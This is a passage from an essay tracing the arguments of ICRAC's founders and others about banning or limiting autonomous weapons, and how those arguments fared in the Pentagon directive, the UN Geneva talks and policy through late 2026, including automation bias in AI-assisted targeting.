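Singer wanted governments either to ban armed autonomous robots or to work out how the law applies to them. In his *Guardian* article of August 2007, Noel Sharkey had called for international rules because the laws of war covered autonomous robots only as standard weapons. He did not yet ask for a ban, and he wrote that remote control raised only the same ethical responsibilities as an ordinary air strike.

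He soon went further, suggesting in an interview reposted in CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"* that governments perhaps consider an international ban on autonomous weapons for the time being. By 2012 he and three colleagues were demanding a treaty.

### Limiting a weapon before anyone has it

One of those colleagues was Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund who had worked on disarmament since the 1980s. He favoured preventive arms control, in which states agree to limit a military technology before anyone deploys it. His examples in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) came from the Cold War. Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and multiple-warhead missiles each made the world more dangerous, and once the superpowers had deployed them, they found it very hard to agree on reductions.

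Altmann described four steps. Researchers first predict what a technology will be able to do, then how armed forces would use it. Next they assess both predictions against a list of criteria, and finally they devise possible limits and ways to verify them. Ideally, governments then negotiate a treaty. The table lists the criteria, which he credited to Neuneck and Mölling, and some of his worries about armed autonomous systems.

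| Aim | What a new technology should not do | Altmann's worries about armed autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve arms control and international law | Endanger treaties, break humanitarian law, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction | They could undermine the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and for at least a decade could not tell combatants from civilians |
| Keep the military situation stable | Destabilise it, start an arms race, or spread dangerous technology | Rival machines at close range could mistake a movement for an attack |
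| Protect people, the environment and society | Endanger health, nature, political systems or infrastructure | They could cause accidents on peacetime patrols and endanger people in occupied countries |

The worry about stability was largely missing from the debate over civilians. If two rivals' autonomous aircraft patrolled the same border, both programmed to react very fast, a false alarm on one side could start a battle that nobody ordered. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because each machine would correctly identify the other as an enemy.

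The criteria are more useful for identifying technologies that deserve attention than for proving that states should ban one, because a weapon can pose several of the listed dangers and still be worth having. Altmann himself noted that more precise targeting could reduce harm to civilians.

Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares*, made a similar case for robots in particular. He feared uninhabited aircraft and submarines that could wait for long periods just outside another country's territory, leaving that country very little time to work out whether an attack had begun. He proposed limiting their range and mission length, or keeping them away from other countries in peacetime. He accepted that robots had military advantages and might even make some aspects of war more ethical, but warned that if every nation pursued these advantages, all of them might end up worse off than if none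 had. Most critics of military robots had asked only for more debate, and Sparrow challenged them to say whether they had "the courage of their convictions".

### Four founders and five points

Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow had read one another's papers and found that they shared many concerns. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that the four met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them electronically. They founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at that meeting. In *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*, Sauer (2011) reposted *New Scientist*'s description of the four as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher.

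In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots. They proposed that it consider:

- the potential of these systems to make armed conflict more likely;
- a ban on armed autonomous systems, because nobody should allow machines to decide to kill people;
- limits on the range and weapons of systems with a human in the loop, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
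- a ban on arming uninhabited systems with nuclear weapons;
- a ban on robot space weapons.

The founders asked states only to discuss a ban, but they wanted the discussion to include remotely controlled weapons, which had not troubled Sharkey much in 2007. Altmann (2010) wrote in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* that the many civilian deaths in American and British drone attacks were one reason for founding the committee. He reported that governments had hardly responded, although conference organisers, including military ones, regularly invited the members to speak.

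The point about autonomous systems combined two different proposals, one to ban armed autonomous systems and one to bar machines from deciding to kill people. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles may be an armed autonomous system, but it does not decide to kill anyone. The committee had to address this difference when it met again.

### The Berlin Statement

ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. According to The Guardian's *Robot warfare* (2010), the participants included Red Cross representatives, military advisers, human rights lawyers, peace activists and opponents of the arms trade. A majority voted for a longer statement. ICRAC dates the endorsement to October, but the Moral Machines blog post *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) quoted the text on 25 September.

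The majority wanted states to prohibit any further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots. They also wanted states to give up robotic space weapons and not to put nuclear weapons on new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems. The word "new", which was not in the mission statement, makes the last demand more realistic. A nuclear missile is already an uninhabited vehicle, so without that word a treaty on robots might have required the nuclear powers to scrap their missiles.

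Under the statement, tele-operated weapons would stay legal, but states would accept limits on their range, payload, endurance and the number fielded in each class. States would also restrict armed machines below a minimum size. Altmann feared tiny robots because a state could hide them inside an enemy's command centres before a war. The statement gives no figures for these limits.

The signatories thought it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. In a note, they applied this to decisions to injure or incapacitate people as well as kill them, and to decisions to start a battle or a war. Their position is stricter than Singer's proposal, which would have let robots use non-lethal weapons by themselves. It would also stop Canning's robot from using a pain beam unless a person approved.

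The same note allows exceptions where automation "has long been customary" or where there is a compelling case that people need it for protection from immediate threats. The Phalanx qualifies on both grounds. But landmines have been customary for even longer, and a government could argue that an automatic sentry gun protects its border guards from immediate threats. The signatories rejected in advance the excuse that robots must be able to decide on violence in order to defend themselves and win. They left precise definitions to treaty negotiators, which is reasonable for a three-day workshop, but how much the treaty would prohibit depends on those definitions.

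The participants disagreed about the wording of the statement and about ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could not vote or sign because of where they worked. The 21 listed endorsers include the four founders, along with Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who had been consultants to the Navy study, and Armin Krishnan. Krishnan had written in 2009 that an outright ban was unlikely to succeed and might not be desirable, and he preferred to ban only some offensive types. The signatures are good evidence that people with quite different views wanted international limits, but weaker evidence that they agreed on which ones.

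The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* mocked the meeting and the founders' credentials, including Sparrow's work on male pregnancy. The article also raised a real objection, that if the United States gave up drone strikes, it might use piloted bombers instead and kill more people. Sparrow had accepted something similar when he compared drones with shelling from a battleship and bombing from a B-52. The objection is much weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies could replace those with tele-operated ones.

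### Whether anyone could check

The signatories called their principle on the use of force "verifiable and enforceable". About eighteen months earlier, Sparrow had written that verifying what robotic weapons can do would be extremely difficult. Two drones with the same engines and sensors may have very different abilities because they run different software. Engineers can develop that software in a simulator and install it later, so an inspector who examines a tele-operated drone cannot be sure that it will stay tele-operated. Controlling research would also be hard, because university work on robot football or pattern recognition has military uses too. Still, Sparrow argued that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons manage similar problems to some extent, and that the difficulty was a reason to start early.

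States would also be tempted to cheat. The signatories welcomed the prospect that their principle would make armed robots less effective, particularly against other robots. But if autonomous drones usually beat tele-operated ones, a state could gain a large advantage by hiding autonomous software in its drones. The proposed limits on tele-operated weapons would have been easier to enforce, because inspectors can count and measure aircraft.

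Because of these problems, Wallach and Allen later proposed an alternative to a treaty. As Altmann and colleagues summarise it, the US president would issue an executive order limiting when American autonomous weapons may start using lethal force. Other countries might then follow, until the principle became part of humanitarian law. The Navy study's objection was that a country that stops alone mainly handicaps itself. This applies to the executive order if no other country follows, but not to the Berlin Statement, which called for an international agreement.

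An international agreement needs the consent of the strongest military powers. Altmann points out in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that no authority above states can regulate their weapons, so limits can come only from voluntary agreements. In 2009 Sparrow thought the United States was too far ahead to have much reason to negotiate, though he expected others to challenge its lead within two or three decades.

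### Alston's report to the General Assembly

In August 2010, a month before the Berlin workshop, Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject in a report to the General Assembly. He cited Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow, Arkin and the Navy study. He thought human rights groups had neglected robots partly because the subject sounded like science fiction and much of the information stayed inside military research establishments. Rich countries were developing the technology, while poorer ones would suffer more of the harm.

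Alston also gave examples of systems already in use. Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers along its border with Gaza. In March 2010 these guns reportedly killed one person and injured four, and media accounts left it unclear whether the victims were farmers or gunmen. Soldiers decided whether to fire, but there were plans for a system that would need no human at all. Alston also cited the US military's admission that, to save soldiers' lives, it had rushed robots to Iraq and Afghanistan without establishing their reliability in the usual way.

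Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers, rather than asking for a ban. The group would consider requiring robots to be at least as safe as comparable crewed systems, testing them before deployment, and fitting them with recorders so that investigators could establish what happened. A robot that met Arkin's standard could satisfy such rules, whereas the Berlin Statement would prohibit it however well it performed. But Alston also wanted the group to address whether lethal force should ever be fully automated.

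Alston complained that people used "autonomous" in conflicting ways. The resulting confusion appears in his own report, which lists the Israeli Harpy among weapons whose targets a human chooses, although the Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself.

Christof Heyns, who had succeeded Alston, took the request to the General Assembly's human rights committee that October. Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2010), described the request as an apparent reference to American drone strikes, which people controlled.

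### Whether autonomous weapons were inevitable

In 2012 the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive in small steps and a treaty banning them would be unworkable. Asaro and Sharkey replied in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) wrote that inventions seem inevitable only in hindsight. Many attempts to sell the light bulb failed before one succeeded, and its spread depended on electricity networks. Even if engineers will probably build autonomous weapons, armies still have to adopt them, and international rules can affect that choice. The gradual development of these weapons does not justify them either, because small changes that each seem acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. These arguments counter the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable,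 but they do not show that a ban would work.

Sharkey also thought autonomous warfare could be prevented, but not by existing law. States must already review new weapons, yet he knew of no state that had determined whether autonomous robots were lawful. The 1980 convention on conventional weapons could in principle cover them, as it covers blinding lasers. But a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, which can happen quickly, as it did with the Predator, and by then it might be too late. He also feared that a state losing a war would plead necessity to justify using such robots. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

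Sharkey's model for a ban was the treaties prohibiting anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which coalitions of campaigners had promoted. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, but he thought these weapons had seen little substantial use since. That no longer holds, as Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions heavily, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the mine treaty. Asaro's more modest claim holds up better. He wrote that the two bans had made the weapons harder to produce profitably and to use without international repercussions.

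The treaties also differ from what Sharkey wanted because mines and cluster bombs had already injured many people, whereas autonomous weapons had few if any known victims in 2012. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely.

### Asaro's argument from due process

Sharkey's and Altmann's legal objections depended mainly on what machines could not yet do. In 2010 Altmann expected computers to fall short of a capable human commander for another one or two decades. If robots later did consistently better than people, he wrote, one could argue that the law would even demand replacing the humans. (He added that machines as intelligent as people might be dangerous enough to justify a general ban on developing them.)

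Asaro wanted a reason that better software could not remove. His argument is roughly this:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid being arbitrary, the decision needs a human who considers whether the rules really justify killing in this case.
3. A commander may delegate that decision only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, which a machine cannot.
4. Therefore nobody may let a machine start using lethal force without a human decision in each case.

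He supported the second premise with a comparison to courts. He understood due process as the right to question a rule and its application, and to appeal to human reason. Replacing judges with a computer would take away this right, even if the computer made fewer mistakes. He thought the laws of war also presuppose human judgement, since they require combatants to interpret a situation and weigh the lives at risk.

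Asaro thought human approval was adequate only if the person had training, information and enough time to think, and was accountable for the decision. Someone who presses a button for each target on a fast-moving list may be "no better than an automaton". If a machine can recognise civilians better than soldiers can, he thought it should advise soldiers, not replace them. This is a good reply to Arkin when there is time for advice. Asaro was willing to discuss exemptions for cases where there is not, such as an incoming missile.

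The comparison with courts is much weaker on a battlefield. Soldiers are allowed to shell an enemy position without giving anyone in it a hearing, and the gunners may know nothing about the individuals they kill. If an officer's decision is enough to authorize the shelling, it is unclear why it is not enough to authorize sending an autonomous weapon against the same position. Asaro could answer that the officer has considered this target, whereas a weapon that searches a wide area may find targets nobody has considered. That is a reason to limit where and for how long a weapon may search, but not to ban every weapon that selects a target. Asaro also applied his argument to police and border guards, and it is more persuasive there because they normally need a reason to use force against a particular person.

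By the time Asaro's article appeared, the committee had found allies. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, had already discussed the committee's concerns with other organisations, and Human Rights Watch approached the committee in February 2012. Altmann and colleagues recount that the two groups met several others in New York that October and decided to campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. This aim did not include the Berlin Statement's limits on remotely controlled drones.

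## Which of these arguments entered policy and treaty talks after 2012

Within weeks, on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published the new campaign's main text, *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Both texts deal with problems the founding authors had raised, but only *Losing Humanity* cites those authors. When an official document cites none of them, one can look for their influence only by comparing its wording with theirs. Even a close match is weak evidence, because military lawyers and engineers were working on the same problems.

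### What *Losing Humanity* borrowed

Human Rights Watch adopted most of Sparrow's argument about responsibility. *Losing Humanity* considers the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and concludes that there is no fair and effective way to hold any of them responsible. It cites Sharkey on the subtle cues people use to understand one another and Krishnan on the natural reluctance to kill, which robots would lack. It discusses Arkin's ethical governor as a way to make robots obey the law, but doubts that it would be enough. It also raises the concern that robots would make it easier to go to war. Besides a treaty, the report recommends that roboticists adopt a professional code of conduct, an idea close to Veruggio's roboethics.

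Sparrow's argument became weaker when it entered the policy debate, because it was about machines that have reasons and ends of their own, and the weapons under discussion didn't need them. Human Rights Watch called a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human input, or with so little supervision that the human is effectively out of the loop. Sparrow allowed that an officer may be responsible for a weapon that is only somewhat unpredictable, as with artillery. A government that opposed a ban could therefore answer that the commander is responsible, and quote Sparrow in support.

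### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) lists eight references, all of them the department's own documents. It defines an autonomous weapon in the weak sense that Arkin used. The 2023 reissue, as quoted in Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where the 2012 text had "a human operator". The directive does not apply to mines, the simplest weapons that kill without a human decision.

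The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not specify which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. An officer's decision to send a weapon into an area might satisfy the rule.

Three kinds of weapon may go through the ordinary approval process:

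- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Under the directive's first category, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uninhabited vehicle must not choose new targets when it loses contact with its operator. Sparrow and Singer had predicted that jamming would push armies to let robots fire by themselves. The second category covers the Phalanx and resembles Canning's proposal to let machines target machines. But Canning had reported that Navy lawyers already made much the same distinction, so the rule may well have come from inside the military. The third category is narrower than Singer's suggestion that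 robots acting alone could use non-lethal weapons, since it would not cover a pain beam aimed at a person.

Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, before development and again before fielding. This requirement falls short of the prohibition campaigners wanted.

The directive also fills some of the gaps in the Navy study's account of testing. The armed services test the weapons, the Pentagon's testing office oversees the standards, and the three officials can refuse approval. Testers must consider enemies who adapt and must retest weapons after software changes. The directive still sets no error rate that a weapon must meet. The deputy secretary of defence may also waive everything except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need", which allows the kind of haste that Alston had criticised.

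Later revisions changed fairly little. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was due to expire in November 2022, but the version amended in May 2017 has no expiry date. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the January 2023 reissue did not radically change the policy. However, one change matters for the ethics. The 2012 exception for defensive weapons covered only those protecting people. The 2023 text extends the ordinary approval process to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment, although Arkin's best argument for robots was that they do not need to protect themselves.

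### Heyns and the first meeting in Geneva

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013 on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. His definition is nearly the same as the Pentagon's, but his reasoning follows the founding texts. He wrote that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, states should consider its use unethical and unlawful. This is close to Sparrow's first premise, restated as a claim about law. Like Asaro, Heyns warned that a public whose own soldiers are safe may lose interest in whether its government uses force. He also noted Arkin's point that robots would not act out of revenge or panic. He added an argument from human dignity, which had little place in the early texts.

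Heyns, a UN human rights expert, wanted each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using such weapons until there was an international framework. He did not ask for an immediate ban. By 2013 Arkin, the best-known defender of the technology, also supported a moratorium, but the two disagreed about what should end it. For Arkin it was enough that the robots met the required standard, whereas Heyns wanted states to agree on rules first.

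In May 2014, 87 countries sent delegates to a four-day meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that Sharkey had thought could in principle cover robots. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) describes debating Arkin there on whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Asaro spoke on the morality of keeping humans in control of the decision to kill. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban, but none of them was a leading developer of such weapons. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among those that stressed "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred its own word, "appropriate". Richard Moyes's organisation, Article 36, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" the year before.

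Sharkey announced that ICRAC had fulfilled the first part of its mission. This was fair because the founders had asked states to begin a discussion and states had begun one, but it was much narrower than the founders had wanted. His announcement includes only two of the five points they wanted discussed, the danger of easier wars and a ban on autonomous systems. It omits the limits on tele-operated weapons and the bans on nuclear-armed uninhabited systems and robot space weapons. His account of the meeting also mentions no debate about easier wars.

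### Responsibility turned round

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held two more informal meetings and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Five of the principles resemble arguments from the founding texts.

| Guiding principle of 2019, in paraphrase | Closest early argument | Main difference |
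|---|---|---|
| Humans must keep responsibility, because accountability cannot pass to machines | Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a robot | Sparrow concluded that armies should not use the weapon |
| Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command | The Navy study's claim that a robot is its commander's tool | The principle does not identify which person is responsible |
| Developers should assess and reduce risks at every stage | The Navy study's call for testing in stages | Neither sets an acceptable error rate |
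| States should consider using the technology to uphold the laws of war | Arkin's hope that robots would behave better than soldiers | Nobody has to prove the benefit |
| Policymakers should not describe the technology in human terms | Sharkey's complaint about words like "guilt" and "humane" | Almost none |

The other six principles mostly restate existing law or protect other interests, such as peaceful uses of the technology.

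Responsibility became a stated principle, but states reversed Sparrow's reasoning. He ruled out weapons for which nobody could fairly be blamed, whereas the principle requires a human to be responsible and allows the weapon as long as states meet that requirement. Declaring an officer responsible does not show that blaming him would be fair, which was Sparrow's point. The principle works well enough for weapons with known error rates but would be much harder to apply to one whose errors nobody could have foreseen.

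### Arkin's and Sharkey's arguments in government papers

Some states that opposed a ban adopted a version of Arkin's case. Sharkey recalls that no country argued vigorously for autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their desirability. The United States argued more directly in 2018, when it submitted a paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. It argued that automated functions could make forces more aware of civilians and reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. Arkin had already made the second point, writing that a robot can wait before firing. In 2019 Russia argued that highly automated weapons would hit civilians by accident less often.

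The governments kept Arkin's hope but dropped his condition that robots outperform soldiers before armies use them. The American paper lists ways autonomy might help, but it does not commit the United States to holding back a weapon that does worse than soldiers. Some of the features it cites, such as munitions that deactivate themselves, do not require autonomy in choosing targets.

Sharkey offered his doubts about discrimination as a reason to prohibit the whole class of weapons, but governments turned them into a condition that each weapon and each use must meet. In 2023, for example, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, or designed so that their attacks would always cause excessive civilian harm. Existing law already forbids both. A weapon that attacks ships far from any coast could meet such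 a condition, while one that searches a city for insurgents might not.

This is a reasonable response to better recognition software, because a condition can still apply as machines improve. But it leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and Sharkey had seen no sign that states were doing so.

States also came closer to agreeing on a definition. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This definition uses the weak sense of autonomy, and it covers Sparrow's machines with values of their own only because they, too, would select targets. The United Nations (2026) record of a later meeting shows that on 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a final report that includes a set of elements for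 a possible agreement.

### Easier wars and remotely controlled drones

Asaro's worry that robots would make wars easier to start falls largely outside the Geneva talks. The convention restricts weapons because of what they do to people, such as injuring excessively or striking indiscriminately, and doesn't address how often governments go to war. A state could follow every rule on distinguishing civilians from combatants and still attack its neighbours more often because robots keep its own soldiers safe.

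The UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted in December 2023, expresses concern that they could lower the threshold for conflict, as Asaro argued, and start an arms race, as Altmann feared. But this wording is in the preamble and does not call on states to address either danger. It also covers only autonomous weapons, although the evidence for Asaro's argument came mostly from remotely controlled drones.

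The Berlin Statement's proposed limits on tele-operated weapons fared worst. The Pentagon's directive regulates such weapons mainly to keep them from becoming autonomous when the link fails. In the Geneva talks, most states want human control as the remedy, so a remotely piloted drone counts as part of the solution. Campaigners probably also had a tactical reason for staying silent about tele-operated weapons, since many states that might support a ban on future weapons already owned armed drones or wanted them. The war in Ukraine has made limits on tele-operated weapons much less likely.

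### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

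Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, details how the wording changed during the last night of talks, though Løvold works for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The expert group now has until 2028 to write a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

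The group's new mandate goes slightly further than its previous one. The earlier mandate, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one is to produce the instrument. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but said one could see the glass as half empty.

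Sharkey and Asaro had both argued in 2012 that existing law is not enough, and the dispute was partly about that claim. Russia maintained that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that nobody had written those laws with automated targeting in mind. One compromise draft proposed a new agreement that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Such an agreement could spell out what distinction requires of a weapon, but Asaro's proposed rule that a human must decide on each use of lethal force would need a new obligation.

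Support is much broader in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of the latest resolution, in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Such resolutions do not bind states, but this level of support suggests that supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States would probably not take part.

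### American policy at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with artificial intelligence. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

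The claim of a revolution in warfare has become official. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of an "autonomous and robotic revolution" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said this revolution would affect equipment, doctrine and organisation, which are close to Krepinevich's criteria. The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after a battle won with the longbow. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

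Congress may write part of the older policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The first phrase comes from the directive, and the second is close to the principle states adopted in 2019. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but if the bill became law in that form, only Congress could remove the requirement.

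## What the founding texts assumed and what they left out

The founding authors pictured a weapon that might act alone and a person who ought to stay in charge of it. The phrases now before Congress, "human judgment" and "human responsibility", fit that picture. Later critics have objected that it was too narrow or drawn from the wrong perspective. Some of these objections are right, but others overlook passages in the early texts, often short ones, that had already raised the same point.

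| Charge against the founding authors | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They pictured a robot soldier, not software that recommends targets to people | Mostly right, though Sparrow saw the problem |
| They neglected people's over-reliance on machines | Right about the Navy study, wrong about Singer and Asaro |
| They passed over human dignity | Right about the Navy study; Sparrow had the idea without the word |
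| They wrote from the side that owns the robots | Right about the Navy study, much less so about the others |
| They trusted forecasts of human-level AI | Half right; they borrowed the forecasts more than they believed them |
| Military money shaped their questions | Plausible for the Navy study, but hard to prove |

### A robot soldier or a list of targets

The Navy study's definition requires that some part of a robot move. It therefore excludes a program that sorts surveillance data and gives an officer a list of targets, even if its recommendations lead to many deaths.

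Lin and colleagues wrote that their discussion "may apply equally well" to computer networks, and they gave two civilian examples of how such networks fail. In early 2008, utility computers in Florida shut off power across the state after a small fire at one substation. In 2003, a single fallen tree set off blackouts that affected tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada. Lin and colleagues feared that a military system might also start a chain of events too fast for anyone to stop.

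They also described software that would combine microphones, cameras, ground sensors, temperature readings and aerial reconnaissance to estimate how many combatants were in a house. This is close to what targeting software does now. But in their scenario the estimate goes to a robot, which decides whether to attack. They did not discuss what an officer would do with the estimate.

Sparrow did consider a human who relies on such software when he asked who is responsible if a fighter pilot acts on wrong target labels. This was a good guess about where mistakes would come from, but he used the example only to answer one objection to his main argument.

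Coeckelbergh's *From Killer Machines to Doctrines and Swarms* (2011) was an early challenge to the assumption that military robotics is about single killer machines. It recommended that ethicists study networks and swarms, in which no central controller makes the decisions. The criticism is slightly unfair to Lin and colleagues, who had asked whether groups of robots should have a military hierarchy or none, and what should happen when an aircraft and a ground robot disagree. But they treated these mainly as engineering problems, in which more parts mean more errors, while Coeckelbergh thought that ideas about responsibility would have to change too.

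The philosopher Paul Dumouchel expected responsibility to become more concentrated. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), he points out that a drone is autonomous only as part of a larger system of radars, satellites, analysts, pilots and sensor operators. More autonomy therefore means more people contribute to each killing, but the decision moves up the chain of command because senior officials can watch and direct the killing from far away. When an American drone kills a terrorist commander in a country the United States is not at war with, the government openly claims the strike, and no court is likely to try the president for it. Dumouchel calls this an "accountability gap" because everyone knows who is responsible but nothing happens to them.

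This is a good description of strikes that governments are proud of. After a mistaken strike, officials have an incentive to avoid responsibility, and a system with many contributors lets each of them blame someone else.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system over their own judgement or other evidence. They may act on its bad advice or miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

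Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who checks each target independently and catches 80 per cent of the errors will let four through. An officer who has learned to trust the software and catches only 10 per cent will let 18 through. In both cases the records will show that a human approved every attack.

Singer described automation bias when he wrote that crews are reluctant to overrule their computers. Asaro's 2012 article required that the person approving an attack have enough time and information to think. Sharkey's early articles were mostly about robots with nobody in charge, but his complaint about words like "ethical" applies here too, because people will trust a machine more readily if its makers call it ethical. He discussed automation bias by name in later work on how people should supervise weapons.

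In his 2010 interview, Asaro also proposed a remedy and compared it with two other ways to design a remotely operated weapon ethically. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who taught interface design at MIT, wanted engineers to agree on values, such as limiting civilian deaths, and use them to compare possible designs. Arkin's governor would block unlawful shots. Asaro objected that both approaches treat ethics as a black box. He asked whether he would really be more ethical if his gun would not fire at innocent people, or just less likely to shoot them.

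He wanted engineers to start by studying how operators make lethal decisions, including what information they use and how emotion, empathy and stress affect them. Engineers could then build systems that filter the information and show how and when each piece was obtained and how reliable it is. These details would help an operator question bad advice if there were time to read them, but would help less with a danger the system had not detected.

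Lin and colleagues worried more about the human than about the machine. They wrote that people are often bad at estimating risks, and that keeping a human in the loop would soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency" and probably make risk assessment worse. They came closest to the problem of over-reliance when they discussed dependence on technology. They raised the concern that surgeons might forget how to operate if robots did it for them, but replied that people keep calculators even though their arithmetic has suffered. The comparison suits targeting poorly. Calculators are almost never wrong, so trusting them does little harm, whereas an officer's ability to question a target matters most when the software has made a mistake.

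The usual argument for relying on machines is that people are too slow. Supporters of the American missile defence plan known as Star Wars had argued that defence and retaliation should be automatic. Asaro replied that if a surprise attack is very unlikely, a malfunction may be the greater danger. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false launch were 1 in 1,000, the automatic system would be ten times as likely to start a nuclear war by mistake as to face a real attack. He also mentioned exercises in which many people who did not know it was an exercise did not "push the button" when ordered. His argument is much weaker for the Phalanx, because attacks on warships are more likely in wartime and a false alarm usually does far less harm.

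A strike on a school in 2026 shows which of these early arguments are still useful. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Sparrow's main argument does not apply, because nothing suggests that a machine with ends of its own chose the school. Arkin's governor could have blocked the strike only if its data had identified the building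 as a school. If the press reports are right, Asaro's proposal fits best, since an officer who could see how old the intelligence was would have had a reason to check it. Sparrow's point about the pilot also applies, because whoever failed to update the intelligence may deserve more blame than whoever approved the strike. Both points would hold even if Palantir is right, since old intelligence can mislead people without AI.

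### Dignity as a slippery slope

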